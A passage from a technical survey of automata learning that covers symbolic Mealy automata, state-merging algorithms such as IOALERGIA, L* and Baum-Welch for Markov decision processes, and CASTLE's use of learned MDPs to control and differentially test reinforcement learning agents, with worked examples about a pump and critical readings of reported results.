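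This algorithm applies each split to the whole machine, even if the distinction matters in only one state. *Inferring Automata with State-Local Alphabet Abstractions* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen) combines the algorithm with alphabets that differ from state to state.

Sometimes the right class depends on what happened earlier. Whether a login is correct depends on the password the user registered, so no fixed division of passwords into classes works. The mapper of Aarts and colleagues therefore remembers the first and last value of each parameter, and its symbols record whether a new value equals a remembered one. For a simple login procedure, all possible comparisons give 164 input symbols, and the learning software they used slows down severely above about 20. Their tool, Tomte, starts with no comparisons, adds one when a test reveals a conflict, and ends with seven symbols for this procedure.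 Tomte learned correct models of all eight test systems, including the internet telephony protocol SIP. But it handles only systems that compare values for equality and never calculate with them, which excludes a simulator of a tank because the simulator has to add.

### Predicates on transitions

The method of Howar and colleagues can only determine which symbol a new valve setting belongs to by running it on the system. A *symbolic automaton* instead labels its transitions with conditions, such as "level below 200".

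This suits a policy with continuous observations. Suppose a policy reads the level in whole centilitres from 0 to 300. It fills until the level reaches 200, then drains until the level falls below 100, then fills again. An ordinary Mealy machine for it needs 301 inputs and 602 transitions. A *symbolic Mealy automaton* has the same two states, filling and draining, and only four transitions:

| State | Condition on the level | Action | Next state |
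| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filling | below 200 | fill | Filling |
| Filling | 200 or more | drain | Draining |
| Draining | 100 or more | drain | Draining |
| Draining | below 100 | fill | Filling |

Irie, Waga and Suenaga's *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) gives an algorithm, $\Lambda^*_M$, for learning such machines. It runs a variant of $L^*$ on a small set of concrete inputs and generalizes the result to all the others. When the inputs are whole numbers, it extends each tried input's behaviour upwards to the next tried input. If the policy in the filling state filled at level 0 and drained at level 237, the algorithm's hypothesis is that it drains from 237 upwards. A separating word that contains 210 moves the boundary to 210, and one that contains 200 moves it to 200, the correct boundary. Irie and colleagues call the inputs that settle all the boundaries *essential*.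 For this policy, 0, 100 and 200 are enough.

Irie and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most $n + e$ equivalence queries if the teacher's separating words contain only essential inputs. Here $n$ is the number of states and $e$ is the number of essential inputs. Random tests aren't restricted to essential inputs. Once the guessed boundary is at 201, only the observation 200 can reveal the remaining mistake, and a random level hits it once in 301 tries on average. With real-valued levels, random tests would bring the guess closer to the true boundary, but it would practically never reach it.

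In the experiments, the teacher had a complete model of the target. The algorithm learned a controller for a Mars helicopter with 36 equivalence queries and 6,516 output queries in 11 seconds. Learning an automatic gearbox took 66 equivalence queries, about 86,000 output queries and 41 minutes. Both used about half the theoretical maximum number of output queries. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher with a model of the target is not very realistic, and leave black-box systems to future work. The results therefore show how many queries the learner needs when it doesn't have to find the boundaries itself, which is the hard part with a neural network.

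### An automaton that collects training data

In 2019, Aichernig and colleagues used a mapper and an automaton to produce the training data for a neural network. They learned the automaton from a simulation of two remote-controlled trucks in a platoon, where the second truck automatically keeps its distance from the first. The learner controlled the first truck's acceleration, which could take any value from −1.5 to 1.5 m/s². The mapper reduced this range to five values, each held for half a second, and added a sixth input that held a constant speed for two seconds. It also divided the distance between the trucks into seven ranges, and the lowest, below the length of a truck (0.43 m), meant "crash".

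Aichernig and colleagues added the long constant-speed input to the original alphabet after inspecting the learned machines by hand and noticing that crashes were more likely after several steps at constant speed. The mapper also reads only one output per input, an eighth of a second before the next input begins. If the distance fell below 0.43 m and recovered during the two seconds, the learner would not detect it.

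The learner ran about 260,000 tests, which produced 2,841 crashes, and stopped with a machine of 6,011 states. Aichernig and colleagues don't claim that this machine is correct. They used it as a map for finding interesting behaviour, and recorded the concrete signals of new tests that started from it. They then trained a recurrent network (an LSTM) on these recordings to predict the trucks' speeds and distance, and measured how often it was wrong about whether a sequence ends in a crash:

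| Source of the training sequences | Number of sequences | Wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random inputs | 200,000 | 7.23% |
| Tests made while learning the automaton | 200,000 | 2.77% |
| Tests that cover the automaton's transitions | 1,000 | 6.16% |
| Tests that steer the automaton towards a crash | 500 | 5.22% |
| Tests that steer the automaton towards a crash | 5,000 | 2.55% |

The reduction in training data is large, but the evaluation favours the last method. All 86,800 evaluation sequences came from the same crash-directed generator, although none were in the training data. They also used the same six inputs, so the results don't show how well the network predicts a crash after an acceleration of, say, 1.1 m/s².

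### Symbols from robot demonstrations

In these studies, people chose at least the first version of the alphabet. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, the 2026 study of robot policies with a built-in Mealy machine, takes its symbols from the data. It starts with recorded demonstrations, consisting of camera images, joint positions and actions, without any labels for the phases of the task. The method has five steps:

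1. A vision network turns each observation into a vector, and HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that determines the number of clusters itself, groups the vectors. Each cluster becomes an input symbol.
2. A recurrent network reads the symbols and actions so far and summarizes them in another vector. Its training pulls consecutive summaries together while the symbol stays the same and pushes them apart when it changes.
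3. A variant of $L^*$ collects representative summaries as states. If the recordings lead from a known state to a summary that is not similar enough to any representative, it becomes a new state.
4. Each transition stores how often the recordings lead to each next state and the average action taken.
5. The machine must be able to follow test trajectories with actions close to its averages. If it can't, the method adds the start of the failed trajectory to its representatives and repeats the construction.

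During control, the machine supplies the average action for the current state and symbol, and a second network adds a correction.

The method keeps the vocabulary of $L^*$, but it answers membership queries only by looking them up in the recordings, so it cannot try a symbol in a state where no demonstration contains it. The evidence for separate states is also weaker. Ordinary $L^*$ separates two states when the system gives different outputs after them, whereas this method separates them when two vectors are less similar than a threshold chosen by the user. The proof that the hypothesis never has too many states therefore no longer applies. The robot's success rate was highest at intermediate thresholds, and the study lists sensitivity to such settings as a limitation.

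The resulting policies performed well. The table gives their success rates and those of the best competitor in each comparison. FLOWER and $\pi_{0.5}$ are large models that turn images and instructions into actions.

| Task | With automaton | Best competitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 76.0% | 73.6% (Gaussian mixture policy) |
| Inserting a peg, simulated | 63.2% | 53.1% (Gaussian mixture policy) |
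| Five actions in a fixed order, simulated | 96.8% | 90.6% (FLOWER) |
| Five actions that depend on each other, simulated | 28.2% | 21.9% (MDT, a diffusion model) |
| Stacking Lego, real robot | 88.2% | 58.8% ($\pi_{0.5}$) |
| Sorting objects by colour, real robot | 94.1% | 76.5% ($\pi_{0.5}$) |
| Hanging up a hanger, real robot | 94.1% | 64.7% ($\pi_{0.5}$) |

On the real robot, the policy had 23 million parameters and $\pi_{0.5}$ had 3.4 billion. All the real-robot percentages are multiples of 1/17, which suggests 17 attempts per task. The lead in Lego stacking would then be 15 successes to 10.

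These figures measure the whole policy, including the correcting network, so they don't show how well the machine describes it. In the peg task, the most successful policy had a machine whose average actions only loosely matched the demonstrated ones. The study interprets this as a sign that the machine captured the general intention without overfitting. But the machine doesn't limit the network's correction, so a model checker's result for the machine is weak evidence of where the robot's arm will go. A language model chose the state names in the study's diagrams, such as "Hold", by labelling representative examples from the clusters.

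## Learning stochastic automata by merging states

The automaton inside the robot policy stores how often the recordings lead from one state to the next, but which moments count as the same state depends on a similarity threshold on vectors. ALERGIA, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, uses the counts to identify matching states. It learns from recorded traces of a system with random outputs, so it suits a simulator that samples its predictions. The original algorithm handles systems without inputs. Mao and colleagues extended it to systems with inputs as IOALERGIA, which returns a deterministic labelled MDP.

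A small example is a neural simulator of the pump that fills the tank. It takes the inputs *run* and *rest* and outputs "ok" or "crash". Running the pump crashes it with probability 0.10 if it is cold and 0.24 if it is hot, and otherwise leaves it hot. A rest always cools the pump, and after a crash every output is "crash". The output never includes the temperature, but the trace determines it, because a working pump is hot exactly when the last input was *run*. The simulator is therefore a deterministic labelled MDP with the states cold, hot and crashed.

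### From a tree of counts to an automaton

IOALERGIA works as follows:

1. Turn the traces into a *frequency prefix tree*. The root is the start of every trace, and each other node stands for one sequence of inputs and outputs with which some trace begins. Each edge carries the number of traces that pass through it.
2. Colour the root red and its children blue. Red nodes are the states found so far, and blue nodes are the candidates.
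3. Take the first blue node in a fixed order and compare it with the red nodes. If the compatibility test finds no difference from one of them, merge the two. The arrow into the blue node now leads to the red node, and the blue node's subtree folds into the red node's, with the counts added wherever both have the same branch.
4. If the blue node differs from every red node, colour it red, since it is a new state.
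5. Colour blue every other node that is one arrow away from a red node, and go back to step 3. Stop when there are no blue nodes left.
6. Divide each count by the total for the same state and input, which turns the counts into probabilities.

With plenty of data from the pump, the root is the cold state. The node for rest/ok has the same label and crash frequency as the root, so it merges with the root and becomes a loop. The node for run/crash has a different label, so it becomes a new state. The node for run/ok has the root's label but a higher crash frequency after *run*, so it becomes the hot state. Every later node merges with one of these three. If 240 of the hot state's 1,000 recorded runs are crashes, step 6 gives it a crash probability of 0.24.

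### The compatibility test

Two nodes are compatible if they have the same label, if every output follows every input with a similar frequency in both, and if their corresponding children are compatible as well. For "similar", ALERGIA uses a bound that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Suppose an output followed an input $f_1$ times in $n_1$ visits to one node and $f_2$ times in $n_2$ visits to the other. The frequencies count as different if

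$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right).$$

By Hoeffding's bound, a frequency based on $n$ independent visits lies within $\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}\,/\sqrt{n}$ of the true probability with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The right-hand side is the sum of the two nodes' margins. If both nodes have the same true probability, a single comparison therefore finds no difference with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^2$, or about 90% for $\alpha = 0.05$.

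The user controls only this kind of mistake, which splits one state into two. The opposite mistake, merging two different states, is more dangerous. Suppose a log of the pump contains 100 runs from the cold node with 10 crashes, and 25 runs from the hot node with 6 crashes. The frequencies are 0.10 and 0.24, a gap of 0.14. For $\alpha = 0.05$ the square root is about 1.358, so the threshold is $1.358 \times (0.1 + 0.2)$, or about 0.41. The gap is far below the threshold, so the two states merge.

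If these are all the runs in the log, the merged state crashes in 16 of 125 runs, or 12.8%, and the automaton no longer has a separate, riskier state. A model checker would compute a probability of about 75% that the pump crashes at least once in ten consecutive runs, compared with 92% in the simulator.

If both nodes have the same number of visits, a gap of 0.14 exceeds the threshold once each has 377. Even then, the observed gap will be too small about half the time, because the frequencies vary by chance. Separating the states with 98% probability takes about 720 visits to each node. The test needs many visits to find a difference because Hoeffding's bound holds whatever the true probabilities are. A standard two-proportion test at the 5% level would separate frequencies of 0.10 and 0.24 after about 55 visits to each node.

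Very small samples pass the test whatever they contain. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and seven visits to each node, the threshold is above 1, so two nodes pass even if one always crashed and the other never did. Nodes also pass for any input that has no visits in the log. Most nodes deep in the tree have only a few visits, so they tend to merge with whichever red node is tried first.

A smaller $\alpha$ raises the threshold and gives a smaller automaton. Mao and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by running the algorithm repeatedly and keeping the automaton with the highest score on the *Bayesian information criterion*,

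$$\log P_A(S) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|Q|\,|I|\,|O|\,\log N.$$

Here $P_A(S)$ is the probability that automaton $A$ gives to the data, $N$ is the number of symbols in the data, and $|Q|$, $|I|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of states, inputs and outputs. This score would not have kept the hot state separate in the small log, because keeping it raises the first term by only about 1.5 but adds at least 9.7 to the penalty.

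### Changing the rule for merging

AALpy, the Python library for automata learning that Muškardin designed, makes it easy to try other rules. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) presents a general version of the red-blue procedure. It stores the data as an automaton with a count on each transition, whatever kind of model the user wants. The user chooses whether outputs belong to states or transitions and whether transitions are deterministic, nondeterministic or random. The user also supplies a compatibility test and, optionally, a score for ranking possible merges. Implementing IOALERGIA this way takes about 20 lines of code. The generality makes the framework slower, and on standard benchmarks for learning DFAs it took six to seven times as long as LearnLib, an established Java library.

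To show how different rules behave with little data, von Berg and Aichernig simulated a car alarm with two inputs, one that locks or unlocks the car and one that opens or closes its doors. When the car is locked but open, the system fails to detect a closing door 10% of the time. Each algorithm received 200 random traces of 10 to 20 steps.

IOALERGIA, with $\alpha = 0.05$, merged too aggressively and returned one state too few. A second version applied the test to the partly merged automaton instead of the original tree, so that each comparison could use more visits. This did no better, and it violates the independence assumption of Hoeffding's bound. A third version scored each possible merge by the number of comparisons that supported it and made the best-supported merge first. Its result was closer to the true structure but still did not match it.

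Combining the two changes left one mistake, as did a version with the built-in rule that the car's physical state depends only on whether the numbers of lock and door inputs are odd or even. Both merged the faulty armed state into the fault-free one, so the automaton contained less information about how to reproduce the fault. Another algorithm, which assumed that the system was deterministic and that about 1% of the outputs were wrong, learned a perfect model of the alarm without the fault. This is the worst result for someone looking for rare failures in a neural simulator, because the algorithm treats the failure as noise and the automaton looks correct.

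### Convergence and its conditions

With unlimited data, these mistakes disappear. According to Mao and colleagues, IOALERGIA eventually finds the structure of the true model, up to states that behave identically, and its transition probabilities then converge to the true ones. For every LTL formula, the highest and lowest probabilities over all schedulers therefore converge to the true values with probability one.

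The source must be a deterministic labelled MDP with finitely many states. The traces must be independent runs that meet the two earlier conditions on trying every input and on recording length. The lengths must also have no upper limit, because a state that takes 50 steps to reach never appears in recordings of 40 steps. $\alpha$ must shrink as the data grow, because a fixed $\alpha$ would keep producing false differences. If it shrinks like a power of the sample size, only finitely many occur. The threshold still goes to zero, since $\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}$ grows much more slowly than the number of visits.

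The result doesn't bound the number of traces needed for a given error. It also doesn't extend to PCTL, a logic in which one probability bound can contain another. One such formula requires that, with probability at least 0.8, the first run leaves the pump in a state where the next run crashes it with probability at most 0.24. The first run leaves the pump hot with probability 0.90, so the formula is true exactly when the hot state meets the 0.24 bound. The true crash probability in the hot state is exactly 0.24, so however much data there is, an estimate of 0.2401 makes the formula false and an estimate of 0.2399 makes it true.

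Mao and colleagues tested IOALERGIA on a slot machine with three reels, spun one at a time. The version with ten spins has 1,727 states. IOALERGIA found 1,725 of them from 1.28 million recorded symbols and all of them from 2 million. But each state's label contained the symbols on the reels and the number of spins so far, so the states could be told apart largely by their labels.

### When the labels hide a state

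For a second slot machine, Mao and colleagues added another bar to the middle reel. The two bars look the same but affect the other reels differently. After one, the third reel shows a bar with probability 0.30, and after the other, with probability 0.05. The same spin can now lead to two different states with the same label, so the source is no longer a deterministic labelled MDP.

With four spins, this machine has 510 states. IOALERGIA learned 437, the same number as for the machine with a single bar, because it couldn't separate states that differ only in the hidden bar. When the first two reels show bars, the highest probability of a third bar on the next spin is 0.30. In the learned models, it is between 0.03 and 0.07.

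The value for four spins, 0.07, is a sensible average. If the player spins the reels from left to right and the first shows a bar, a bar on the middle reel is the unfavourable kind nine times out of ten, so the average is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.075$. More data would make this average more precise but would not recover the state with probability 0.30. If the third bar stood for a crash, the model would hide a state about four times as dangerous as the average.

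The learned models still approximated the overall probabilities of winning each prize well. They were worse at choosing the best next spin, although in most cases better than chance.

Another remedy is to keep more of the history in each state. In general, the algorithm can learn only a deterministic approximation of such a source, often with more states than the source itself. An output that noisily reflects a hidden variable can require a separate state for each degree of belief about that variable, and there may be infinitely many.

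### L* with counts in the table

Tappler and colleagues developed a version of $L^*$ for MDPs that collects its own data. Its observation table has the same form as for Mealy machines, but each cell contains the number of times each output occurred. Two rows belong to the same state if the Hoeffding test finds no difference in any column. The learner also treats two rows as different if it has sampled both prefixes often enough and an output has occurred after one but never after the other.

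The learner directs transitions with too few samples to an extra state labelled "chaos", so the hypothesis shows where data are missing. It then repeats the rarely sampled sequences until the chaos state can no longer be reached. IOALERGIA, in contrast, treats missing data as agreement between states.

Instead of asking equivalence queries, the learner runs tests that aim for randomly chosen states of the hypothesis and mix in random inputs. Any output that is impossible under the hypothesis gives a separating word. The learner also compares the hypothesis with all the data collected so far. Learning normally stops when nearly all rows (99% in most of the experiments) are compatible with exactly one state.

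Tappler and colleagues compared this algorithm with IOALERGIA on simulated systems whose true models they knew. Both algorithms received about the same number of outputs, and IOALERGIA's traces came from uniformly random inputs. In the gridworlds, a robot moves over different terrains and sometimes slips onto a neighbouring tile. The consensus protocol lets two processes agree on a value by tossing coins. The distance in the table is 0 for equivalent models and at most 1, and it gives less weight to differences that appear later.

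| System | Outputs sampled | True states | States, $L^*$ | States, IOALERGIA | Distance, $L^*$ | Distance, IOALERGIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gridworld 1 | 3.1 million | 35 | 35 | 21 | 0.144 | 0.524 |
| Gridworld 2 | 3.7 million | 72 | 72 | 31 | 0.112 | 0.576 |
| Consensus protocol | 0.54 million | 272 | 163 | 94 | 0.114 | 0.448 |
| Slot machine | 4.8 million | 109 | 109 | 86 | 0.163 | 0.298 |
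| Slot machine, more data | 24.3 million | 109 | 109 | 97 | 0.049 | 0.252 |

The differences affect model checking results. In the first gridworld, the robot can reach its goal within 11 steps with a probability of at most 0.962. The model from $L^*$ gives 0.965 and the one from IOALERGIA gives 0.231.

The slot machine here is smaller than the one Mao and colleagues used, but it is much harder to learn because its display doesn't include the number of rounds left and the probability of a bar falls from round to round. The learner has to tell states apart by small differences in frequency, and IOALERGIA still missed 12 of the 109 states after 24 million outputs.

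IOALERGIA's disadvantage may come partly from its settings. Tappler and colleagues followed the convergence theory and set its $\alpha$ to 10,000 divided by the total length of the traces, or about 0.003 for the first gridworld, compared with 0.05 for $L^*$. The smaller value raises the threshold by about a third, so IOALERGIA needed about 1.7 times as many visits to detect the same difference. They also ran IOALERGIA on the traces that $L^*$ had chosen, but it was less accurate overall than with random traces.

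$L^*$ took more computing time, about two minutes compared with 21 seconds for the first gridworld and five hours compared with nine minutes for the larger slot machine run. On a slow system, sampling would take longer than either algorithm.

The consensus protocol shows a limit of both algorithms. Under the worst scheduler, the two processes finish with different values with probability 0.107. Both learned models give this event probability 0, so a model checker run on either one would report that disagreement is impossible. The protocol takes at least 14 steps to finish, and the learner never reached many of its states.

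Tappler and colleagues prove that their algorithm also converges to the correct model with probability one. But the proof assumes uniformly random tests and an $\alpha$ that shrinks with the data, so it doesn't cover their experiments, which used guided tests and a fixed $\alpha$ because these worked better.

### Putting random outputs on the transitions

In a *stochastic Mealy machine*, each combination of state and input has a probability distribution over pairs of an output and a next state. The state, input and output determine the next state, so a trace is still enough to identify the machine's current state. Muškardin adapted the sampling-based $L^*$ to these machines, and AALpy's state-merging framework can learn them from recorded traces.

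As with ordinary Mealy machines, this form can reduce the number of states. The faulty coffee machine needs three states as an MDP, labelled "init", "beep" and "coffee". After either "init" or "coffee", a coin produces "beep" and the button produces "init", so a stochastic Mealy machine needs only two states, one for before the coin and one for after it.

Fewer states also mean more data for each. An MDP learner must estimate the behaviour after "init" and after "coffee" separately, because states with different labels can't be merged, while a learner of stochastic Mealy machines can combine the visits. An MDP may need up to one copy of each state for every output, so the difference can be large when there are many outputs. The Mealy form doesn't help with hidden states, however. Two bars that look identical but lead to different states are as much of a problem as in an MDP.

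### Baum-Welch learning

The *Baum-Welch algorithm* uses a fixed number of states, chosen by the user, instead of merging states. It starts from an initial model, which may be random. For each step of each trace, it computes the probability that the system was in each state, given the whole trace and the current model. It counts every transition in proportion to these probabilities, calculates new transition probabilities from the counts, and repeats. The probability of the data never falls between rounds, and the algorithm stops when the increase becomes small. Because a trace can be spread over several possible states, the source doesn't have to be a deterministic labelled MDP.

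*Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (Bacci, Ingólfsdóttir et al., 2021) adapts the method to MDPs and compares it with IOALERGIA on a small gridworld, using 1,000 training traces of ten steps. The average log-likelihood per trace (higher is better) was −4.17 for the true model, −4.90 for a Baum-Welch model with nine states and −13.83 for IOALERGIA's model with ten. On new traces, the Baum-Welch model scored −4.99, while IOALERGIA's model assigned zero probability to some of them. The gridworld was a deterministic labelled MDP, so IOALERGIA would have converged with enough data.

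Results were more mixed for systems without inputs. Bacci and colleagues trained models on 10,000 short sequences from an artificial grammar. With seven states, Baum-Welch was much closer to the source than ALERGIA, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) of 0.086 against 1.256. To get ALERGIA down to seven states, they had to set $\alpha$ to about $10^{-201}$, which is meaningless as an error rate. With 13 to 15 states, ALERGIA had the lower divergence, but Baum-Welch still had the higher likelihood on the test data.

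Bacci and colleagues also developed an active version. It estimates which state the system is in and favours the inputs that it has tried least often there. On the first gridworld from the table above, it started from a 19-state model and used 1,200 traces in total:

| | True model | $L^*$ | IOALERGIA | Active Baum-Welch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traces | | 391,530 | 387,746 | 1,200 |
| States | 35 | 35 | 21 | 19 |
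| Distance to the true model | 0 | 0.144 | 0.524 | 0.364 |
| Reach the goal within 11 steps | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.230 | 0.978 |
| Reach it within 14 steps, avoiding grass | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.158 | 0.466 |
| Reach it within 16 steps, avoiding sand | 0.691 | 0.676 | 0.180 | 0.806 |

With about 0.3% of the traces, active Baum-Welch was more accurate than IOALERGIA on every measure, though its probabilities were off by as much as 0.18. It is a good choice when traces are hard to obtain, but $L^*$ is more accurate when they are easy to obtain. Baum-Welch also needs far more computation per trace, and IOALERGIA was orders of magnitude faster in the experiments with recorded data.

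Baum-Welch calculates each new transition probability from the old one, so a probability of 0 stays at 0. This matters for safety. If the starting model of the pump has no transition from the hot state to a crash, Baum-Welch cannot add one, even if later traces show a hot pump crashing. $L^*$ would treat the same crash as a separating word. Giving every transition in the starting model a small positive probability avoids this problem, but a starting model learned from a few hundred traces, like the one for the gridworld, usually contains many zeros.

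## Markov decision processes learned from the trajectories of reinforcement learning agents

The coffee machines and gridworlds of the previous section produce only a few different outputs. A reinforcement learning agent usually faces an environment whose states are vectors of real numbers, such as the position and speed of a car. It almost never meets the same vector twice, so IOALERGIA would return little more than a copy of the recorded log. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) present CASTLE, which turns such recordings into an MDP with a few hundred states, and test the MDP by using it to control the environment. The test environments are ordinary physics programs, but CASTLE needs only reset and step operations, which a neural simulator also provides.

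### From real-valued states to a labelled MDP

CASTLE starts from episodes (complete runs from a reset to an end) of an agent that already reaches the goal at least some of the time. It then prepares them for IOALERGIA:

1. Reduce the number of dimensions. *Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) finds the directions that best separate the states in which the agent took different actions. Alternatively, a person chooses the features, and checks that small decision trees predict the agent's action as well from these features as from the full state.
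2. Rescale the reduced states and group them with *k-means*, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves the centres until they settle.
3. Label each state with its cluster. The first state of every episode gets the label "init" instead, and the last one gets an additional "goal" or "bad". Running out of time counts as "bad".
4. Run IOALERGIA on the labelled traces. It may split a cluster into several states if the recordings continue differently depending on what came before.

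The first step keeps the information that the agent's actions depend on, but the environment may depend on more. For example, an agent might run the pump from the previous section by looking only at the water level. If the recorded states also include the pump's temperature, neither LDA nor the check with decision trees ensures that it is kept. States with a hot pump and states with a cold pump can then end up in the same cluster, although the hot pump crashes more than twice as often.

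The time limit distorts the learned MDP in a different way. The clock is not part of the state, so the MDP represents a timeout as a random event that can happen in any cluster where a recorded trajectory reached the limit.

### Planning on the model and sampling again

For each state of the learned MDP, the probabilistic model checker PRISM computes the action with the highest probability of eventually reaching the goal. CASTLE uses this policy to record 50 new episodes in the real environment, adds them to the log and learns the MDP again. In most experiments it did this 25 times.

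To apply the policy, CASTLE must track which MDP state matches the current situation. The MDP may have no transition to the cluster that the environment has just reached, so CASTLE keeps a *belief*, which consists of weights on up to four states that add up to 1. It chooses each action with probability equal to the total weight of the states for which the policy chooses that action. After the step, it follows the MDP's transitions for the action and multiplies each weight by a factor between 0 and 1, which is larger the closer the new real state is to the centre of the transition's target cluster. It then keeps the four largest weights and rescales them.

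For example, suppose state A has weight 0.7 and state B has weight 0.3. The chosen action leads from A to a state with a distant cluster (factor 0.2) and from B to a state with a nearby cluster (factor 0.9). The products are 0.14 and 0.27, which normalize to new weights of about 0.34 and 0.66, so the successor of B is now the more likely match.

The update ignores the transition probabilities in the MDP. A transition with probability 0.01 counts as much as one with probability 0.99 if the real state is equally close to both targets. The probabilities still affect which actions PRISM chooses, but the update constantly corrects the estimate of the current state against the real environment. An MDP can therefore give good control in this set-up even if it would drift away from the environment when run alone.

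### Four control tasks

Tappler and colleagues tested CASTLE on four standard tasks: swinging a two-link pendulum up to a target height (Acrobot), landing a spacecraft between two flags (Lunar Lander), building up momentum to get an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car), and keeping a pole upright on a cart (Cartpole). For each task, they recorded 2,500 episodes from a pretrained agent, and they averaged all results over five runs.

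| Task | Features | Clusters | States in final MDP | Reward | Goal reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | hand-made | 256 | 472 | −113 ± 41 | 42% |
| Acrobot | LDA | 256 | 482 | −156 ± 63 | 4% |
| Lunar Lander | hand-made | 512 | 1,122 | 213 ± 80 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander | LDA | 512 | 1,100 | 103 ± 138 | 35% |
| Mountain Car | all | 256 | 363 | −136 ± 28 | 42% |
| Cartpole | all | 128 | 213 | 195 ± 18 | 88% |

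The recordings contained between 210,000 and 560,000 steps per task, so the models are several hundred times smaller than the recordings. On Lunar Lander, the policy with hand-made features earned more reward than two of the three agents trained with deep reinforcement learning and nearly as much as the third. On Cartpole, the average reward was 195, the number of steps that counts as solving the task.

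The automatic features did much worse than the hand-made ones. The Acrobot target was to finish within 100 steps. With a limit of 130 steps, success rates rose to 82% for hand-made features and 35% for LDA. The two Acrobot models have almost the same number of states, as do the two Lunar Lander models, so the size of a learned MDP is a poor guide to its quality. Most of the difference in quality must come from the features, which a person chose for the better models.

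The Mountain Car figures are inconsistent if "goal reached" means reaching the top within the 200-step limit. Each step lowers the score by one point. If 58% of the episodes had taken all 200 steps, the other 42% would have needed only about 48 steps on average to bring the mean to 136, while the pretrained agent needed 110. The 42% probably refers to a stricter target, since the policies complete the task easily according to the text.

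It's also unclear how much IOALERGIA adds to the clustering. The final MDPs have between 1.4 and 2.2 states per cluster, and some of the extra states exist only because the same cluster occurs with and without "goal" or "bad". For Lunar Lander, Muškardin reports the same results with 1,024 clusters instead of 512, which would leave 1.1 states per cluster. The experiments don't include a comparison with an MDP that has exactly one state per cluster, which would show how much IOALERGIA contributes.

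Tappler and colleagues consider CASTLE's data requirements comparable to those of deep reinforcement learning. On Mountain Car, CASTLE used about 490,000 steps, while the pretrained agent had trained for a million. But this agent also supplied the 300,000 steps of demonstrations, so its training should count toward CASTLE's total unless a working agent is already available.

### What one agent's recordings leave out

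A policy computed from the MDP works well if the MDP accurately models the actions that lead to the goal. The MDP's accuracy elsewhere depends on the recorded trajectories.

Suppose an agent controls the pump and rests after every run, so it never runs a hot pump. Its log contains 10,000 runs of a cold pump, of which 1,000 are crashes. The node for run/ok has no recorded runs, so IOALERGIA finds no difference from the root and merges the two. The resulting automaton has a single working state, in which the pump crashes with probability 0.10. With 10,000 runs, the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points, but the automaton also uses this estimate for hot pumps, whose true crash probability is 0.24. For ten runs in a row, a model checker would compute a 65% chance of a crash, compared with 92% in the simulator. Merging adds up the counts, so the automaton doesn't record that all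 of them came from a cold pump.

Even for actions that the agent takes often, the learned probabilities may depend more on the agent than on the environment. Suppose a tank holds 3 litres, each fill adds half a litre, and one cluster covers all levels between 2 and 3 litres. An agent that always enters this cluster at about 2.2 litres never sets off the alarm with its next fill. An agent that enters at any level in the range with equal probability sets it off half the time. The tank is deterministic, but the learned probability of this transition is 0 from the first agent's log and 0.5 from the second's. The learned MDP for Mountain Car also has random transitions because of clustering, since the game's physics is deterministic once the starting position is drawn.

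CASTLE's new episodes correct some of these errors. If the MDP overestimates how well an action works, the planner chooses it, the real outcome is worse than predicted, and the new recordings lower the estimate. A planner maximizing the number of runs would run the pump hot, and after enough crashes IOALERGIA would separate the two states. Underestimates are not corrected this way, because the planner avoids the action and collects no further evidence about it.

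Rare failures are even harder to capture. The Lunar Lander log grows to 3,750 episodes, and a failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes has a 69% chance of being missing from it. The MDP then assigns that failure probability 0. Successful landings don't change this. Tappler and colleagues watched CASTLE's policies and found that failed landings ended with the spacecraft hovering near the landing position, not crashing. They don't state how many episodes they watched, but even 250 episodes without a crash would be compatible with a true crash rate of about 1.2%.

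A very good agent makes this problem worse. The 2,500 Cartpole demonstrations contain about 500,000 steps, or about 200 each, which is the usual time limit in the version of the game with a target of 195. The agent seems to have almost never dropped the pole, so the first MDP was learned from hardly any data on how the pole falls.

### Testing two agents from the same cluster

A learned MDP can also help find failures even if its estimates of how often they occur are unreliable. Muškardin uses CASTLE's models to steer the environment into difficult situations and then hands control to the agent under test.

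In some situations even a perfect agent would fail, so a single failure isn't necessarily the agent's fault. The method therefore compares two agents that start from the same cluster, an approach known as *differential testing*:

1. Choose important clusters. For a state $s$, the importance is $\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is a trained agent's estimate of the future reward after action $a$. It is large where the choice of action matters a lot. The importance of a cluster is the sum over all visits to it in a number of recorded episodes.
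2. For each chosen cluster, run a few rounds of CASTLE with that cluster as the goal, which gives a policy that steers towards it.
3. Follow this policy until the environment reaches the cluster. If the episode ends first, the test is inconclusive.
4. Let one of the two agents take over until the end of the episode, and record whether it fails. Use the other agent in the next test.
5. After each test, compare the two failure rates with Fisher's exact test at the 5% level. Stop if the difference is significant or the maximum number of tests is reached.

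If each agent has completed ten tests, for example, a difference of five failures to none is significant (p ≈ 0.03), but four to none is not (p ≈ 0.09).

Every recorded failure is a real run of the agent, so an error in the MDP can waste tests but can't produce a false failure. This makes the MDP much safer to use for testing than as a source of probabilities. However, a test may put the agent in a situation it would never have reached on its own, so its failure rate in testing doesn't measure how often it fails in use.

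Muškardin applied the method to agents trained with the standard algorithms PPO and DQN on Lunar Lander and Cartpole. According to the conference version of the CASTLE paper, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), the method revealed significant differences in how often the two agents in a pair fail.

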